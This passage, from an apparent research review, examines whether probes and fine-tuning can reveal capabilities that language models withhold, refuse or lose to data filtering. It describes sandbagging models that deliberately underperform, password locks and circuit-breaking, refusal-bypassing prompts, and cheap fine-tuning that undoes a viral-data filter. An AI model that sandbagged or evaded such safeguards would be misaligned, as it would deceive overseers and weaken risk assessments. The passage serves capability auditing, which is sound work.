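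A threshold may also behave differently on new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their agent tests on the same harmless steps they used to measure the results. In the answer-key test, they instead used a threshold that flagged 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On most of the larger models, the axial probe flagged 53 to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest answers. On two small models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20 to 97% of the honest answers.

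Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.008% would take far more harmless data than these studies had. The SHADE-Arena test of the largest Qwen agent included 16,896 harmless steps. A probe with that rate would flag only one or two of them, so the test couldn't distinguish such a probe from one with twice the rate.

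## Dangerous capabilities that are withheld, refused or filtered out

A model can have a dangerous capability, such as helping with cyberattacks, and still score low on a test for it. This matters because AI developers test new models for such capabilities and often take a low score as reassurance. The model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse because its developer trained it to. If the developer removed the relevant data before training, the model may lack the ability but could still have learned something useful from related data. In each case, a probe might find information in the activations that the model's answers don't show.

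### An audit of five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting sandbagging in a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that performed like the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

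The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
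| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model honest would have given three.

In the first phase the team relied mostly on trying different prompts and reading transcripts, and both misled it. Prompting raised the scores of some honest models more than those of Cedar, a sandbagger, although the team had expected sandbaggers to improve most. Yew's repeated failed commands looked suspicious, but it was just a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. An automated reader took Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on one test as a sign that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous score. The team found nothing wrong with Cedar and named it the only model fit to deploy.

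The probes did better. The team trained them, like several of the lie probes, on instructions to be honest or dishonest. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the honest Llama 3.1 8B across many tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it, even when they compared right and wrong answers separately.

However, the team had good reasons not to trust the probes. The red team had trained Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits raised the probes' scores. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary chats, but not against a larger set tried later. On Oak, the probes scored no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team wasn't misled by Oak's scores because it had told the model to underperform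 and seen that they didn't rise.

Probes trained specifically on examples of sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes. They missed Oak, and they missed Cedar's underperformance on a set of reasoning questions. Two sandbaggers are too few to estimate how often such probes succeed. It is also unclear what the probes detected in Cedar, because in tic-tac-toe the deception scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered. Even with a perfect probe of this kind, an auditor would learn only that a model was holding back, not what it could do.

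A model's mistakes can also help distinguish withheld ability from real weakness. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reach chosen scores on multiple-choice questions. It came within 1.9 points of the target on average, but at very low scores up to 97% of its new mistakes fell on one answer letter. A naturally weaker model spread its mistakes over all four letters. On tasks that required software tools, the trained model's mistakes looked much more natural.

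Gan and colleagues also told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability, and it scored 1.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Unless most of its answers were invalid, Claude must have recognized the right answers to avoid them so consistently. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of knowledge, even without a probe.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a question from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level the password unlocked. Demonstrations from other tests had improved Cedar's scores on the hacking puzzles but not Oak's, so the team became less suspicious of Oak. The team ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on a correct solution to one of the puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

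The size of the improvement doesn't show how much a model was withholding. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so about 22 of the 35 points must have come from something other than removing the lock. Honest models also improved, with Baobab gaining 10 points on difficult science questions and Llama 3.1 8B gaining 10 on some reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because they could copy the demonstrated moves against an opponent that always made the same replies. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score on the test, which inflates the gains somewhat.

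Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers fine-tune models on the test's tasks before relying on the scores. They warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than strategic underperformance that a model develops on its own.

### Where the ability is switched off

Two studies from 2026 looked inside sandbagging models to find what holds the ability back. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared activations from honest and sandbagging runs. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v. Instead of steering by a fixed amount along v, Le and colleagues set the activation's position along v to t, its average value in honest runs:

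h → h − (h·v)v + t·v.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the position along v was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply at a threshold about 61% of the way (a position of about 31), and then leveled off. Deleting the direction sets the position to 0, which is below the threshold, and it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy in this model. This threshold may explain why earlier attempts to unlock models by steering failed.

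Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the position to t at five layers recovered 94 to 101% of the lost accuracy on new questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%, and edits along a random direction recovered none of it. Setting the position to t makes the same edit for every question, so it can't supply the answers. A general preference for one answer, like the one that explained much of the steering effect in the false-belief stories, couldn't produce this recovery either, because the correct letter varies from question to question. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a model has knowledge it isn't using.

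The position along v can also be used to detect withholding. A direction computed from school science questions detected it on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity with an AUROC of about 1. But detection failed when the sandbagging had a different origin. The average AUROC was 0.42 when directions were transferred between models prompted to underperform and models fine-tuned to do so. Edits computed from prompted sandbagging also recovered almost nothing in the fine-tuned models. An auditor would therefore need examples of honest behavior from a model with the same kind of lock, which may be hard to obtain. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the lost accuracy.

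Some of the tested models also had a second layer of protection, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations whenever the password is missing. With the password, these models were within 4 points of their original accuracy. Without it, the edit recovered none of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it. Both methods can therefore fail even when the model still has the ability.

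Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, measured how strongly the outputs of different attention heads vary together. In four models instructed to answer wrongly, heads became less connected to their usual groups. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered part of the missing accuracy, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were trying to answer correctly. Switching off these heads and adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 20% to 47%. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also aims to help auditors choose where to intervene.

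Niyigaba and colleagues had much less success with ordinary fine-tuning than Taylor or Le. Two password-locked versions of Mistral reached only 28% and 18% accuracy after full fine-tuning. With five worked examples in the prompt and no training, the same models reached 58% and 51%. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning demonstrations came from MMLU, while the locked models had learned to underperform on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on the wrong test had also failed to unlock Oak.

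### Questions a model declines to answer

When a model openly refuses a question, its refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three small open models for numbers they often decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share with a criminal record. They got an answer for each of 939 occupations by using prompts that bypass refusals, and did the same for countries, political leaders and invented people.

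A linear probe then predicted these answers from the model's activations on the harmless sentence "This document describes [occupation]". The sentence doesn't mention IQ or crime, so the probe can only use what the model represents about the occupation by default. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions explain about half the variance in the answers, and 0.9 means about four-fifths. The probes did significantly worse on Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, though many correlations were still around 0.6.

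These scores measure how well the probe predicts what the model would say, including its prejudices. They don't measure knowledge of facts, because the labels are the model's own answers, and Shrivastava and Holtzman stress that many of the quantities have no reliable true value.

The models also didn't withhold every answer. Gemma 2 9B refused 80% of the questions about an occupation's IQ, but only 10% of those about its share of women and none about its yearly income. Refusal rates averaged 88% for Gemma 2 2B and 48% for Yi. A high correlation is evidence that refused information can be decoded, but only for the questions that the model refuses.

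The probes may also have learned some of the associations themselves. Any useful representation of language places nurses near midwives and lawyers near judges. Given hundreds of labeled occupations, a regression could use these similarities to estimate income or the share of women, even if the model had never formed an estimate. Training the same probe on simple word vectors would give a baseline, but the study doesn't include one. It also reports each probe's result from the layer that scored best on the test data, which makes the correlations somewhat too high.

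Probes trained on the base models, which had not been trained to refuse, often predicted the later versions' answers about as well as probes trained on those versions. Refusal training therefore seems to leave much of the underlying representation in place. Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the models use the decoded information, because the probe's predictions agreed with the models' choices when the models were asked which of two occupations ranked higher. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for the IQ of people in an occupation and for the share who are women. But a model's choices should agree with its own numerical answers whether or not it uses the direction that the probe found, so only an intervention could show that it does.

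The probes did poorly on political leaders and invented people, although the models answered questions about them too. There are no facts about an invented person, so the model may make up a number when asked, and no earlier activation would contain it.

When a model refuses a question, a prompt is usually a more direct test than a probe. One of the two prompts got an answer every time from all three models, so these models could produce the numbers. The study covered only numerical questions, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that refuses to help with a dangerous task could complete it.

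### Genome models trained without certain viruses

Evo 2 is trained on DNA and RNA sequences the way a language model is trained on text. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced the BioRiskEval tests to measure how well this worked on the 7-billion-parameter version.

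One test compares the model's predictions with published measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins, and another compares them with published measurements of virulence for strains of a single virus. The table gives correlations between predictions and measurements, where 0 means no relation. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline language model, are calculated from the percentage improvements that Wei and colleagues report.

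| Source of the prediction | Effects of mutations | Virulence |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own probabilities | 0.03 | not tested |
| Evo 2's own probabilities after fine-tuning | 0.16 | not tested |
| Linear probe on Evo 2 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.10 | about 0.26 |

Evo 2's own probabilities were almost useless for predicting the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning on viral sequences made them nearly as accurate as those of ESM-2, a protein model trained without this filtering. A linear probe on Evo 2 without fine-tuning did about as well. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's activations already contained knowledge that the filter was supposed to keep out.

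The Llama baseline weakens this conclusion. Llama had no special training on such sequences, yet a probe on its activations reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's correlation for mutations and more than half for virulence. Much of the probes' performance must therefore come from their labeled examples and from features of the sequences that almost any model would preserve.

The comparison with ESM-2 is also uneven because only the probe had labels. It learned from 400 labeled mutations in each of 14 experiments and then predicted other mutations from the same experiments. (An appendix describes a different split of the data, so the exact numbers are uncertain.) Holding out whole experiments would show whether the probe had found anything general about viral proteins. For virulence, the probe had only 37 labeled strains, and 0.46 was the best result from any layer on the test strains. Related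 strains have similar sequences and perhaps similar virulence, so a useful baseline would predict each strain's virulence from the most similar labeled strain.

Even if one accepts the scores, they are low. A correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variance, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are still limited and not readily exploitable. After fine-tuning on related viruses, Evo 2 quickly learned to predict the sequences of a species left out of the training data. But when the researchers left out a whole genus, a broader group, prediction improved only modestly in one case and not significantly in the other.

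Wei and colleagues had no copy of Evo 2 trained on the full data to compare with the filtered model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, training them with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.12 and barely affected the correlation for other proteins.

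They also used linear probes on the models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the probes' precision by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models. This is probably because viral proteins fold by the same physics as all other proteins, so a model can learn much of this without training on viral proteins. A successful probe on a filtered model therefore doesn't show that hazardous data got past the filter. Running the mutation probe from BioRiskEval on these pairs of models would show how much of its score depends on the missing data.

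Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, so someone with the data and the skill can undo the safeguard cheaply. This isn't evidence that the filtered model already had the ability, because the fine-tuning supplied the information that the filter had removed.

Estimates of how much text a language model needs to make up for filtering vary enormously. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues cite an earlier study in which restoring a model's performance on filtered topics took up to 305 million tokens. The studies used different models, topics and measures, and learning to predict a kind of text may be much easier than learning to answer difficult questions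 about it. The filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes text about dangerous subjects, although the paper says an ideal filter would remove the text that builds dangerous capabilities. The paper finds filtering highly effective but recommends against using it as the only safeguard.

### From a decoded answer to a capability

For some tasks, a probe is enough to provide the capability. Someone who only needs to rank a list of mutations can do so with a model and a good probe, regardless of how the model's own probabilities rank them. Wei and colleagues are right to count this as a risk of releasing a model's weights. But the ability comes from the model and the probe together, and the labeled examples used to train the probe may have contributed most of it.

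Most dangerous projects require much more than ranking a list: they involve planning, carrying out many steps and noticing mistakes, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it will complete the task in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. A model that checks its work could do better. We can't substitute a probe's accuracy for the 95%, because the model acts on its own answers, which can be wrong even when the probe reads the right one.

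Le and colleagues applied their edit to a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released, and found that a narrow test can be misleading. When they looked only at which answer letter the model favored, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy. When the model had to write its answer freely, the text was often incoherent, and coherent answers recovered only 35% of the gap. The edit had made the information needed to pick a letter available without restoring much of the model's ability to use it in writing.

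A failed probe is equally weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Probes found no sign of sandbagging in Oak, although a password immediately improved its performance. A direction that detected one kind of withholding almost perfectly was useless for detecting another. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token or because the model computes the answer only when asked, as may have happened with the invented people.

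### Estimating the upper limit

Safety decisions depend on the most that a model could do if someone tried hard to bring it out. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and colleagues (2025) that tests which alter a model's weights or activations come closer to this upper limit than tests that only use prompts. Each such test still gives only a lower bound on the best score anyone could get from the model with a given amount of data and computing. An auditor usually can't tell whether a method has reached that score. On Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models, for example, fine-tuning recovered far less than the password unlocked.

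Fine-tuning is still better evidence about S than a probe, because it changes the model's behavior and so lets an auditor test the model on the whole task, whereas a probe answers only one question. Probes take less compute, though, and can help an auditor decide where to look. If a probe's accuracy on a set of questions is well above its floor but the model fails them, the auditor has a reason to fine-tune the model on that subject before trusting the low score.

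Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal hidden ones, and whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an ability the model can gain cheaply is part of the risk, even if the model didn't have it before. If the auditor wants to know whether a model was sandbagging, a newly taught ability can cause a false alarm, as it did with Baobab. Fine-tuning an honest model of similar ability on the same demonstrations gives some idea of how much teaching alone improves performance, though the improvement varied widely among honest models in the audit.

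Fine-tuning also requires correct demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to provide them for open-ended work such as research. An auditor could use demonstrations from easier tasks instead, but these did not restore any of the ability that Oak was withholding.
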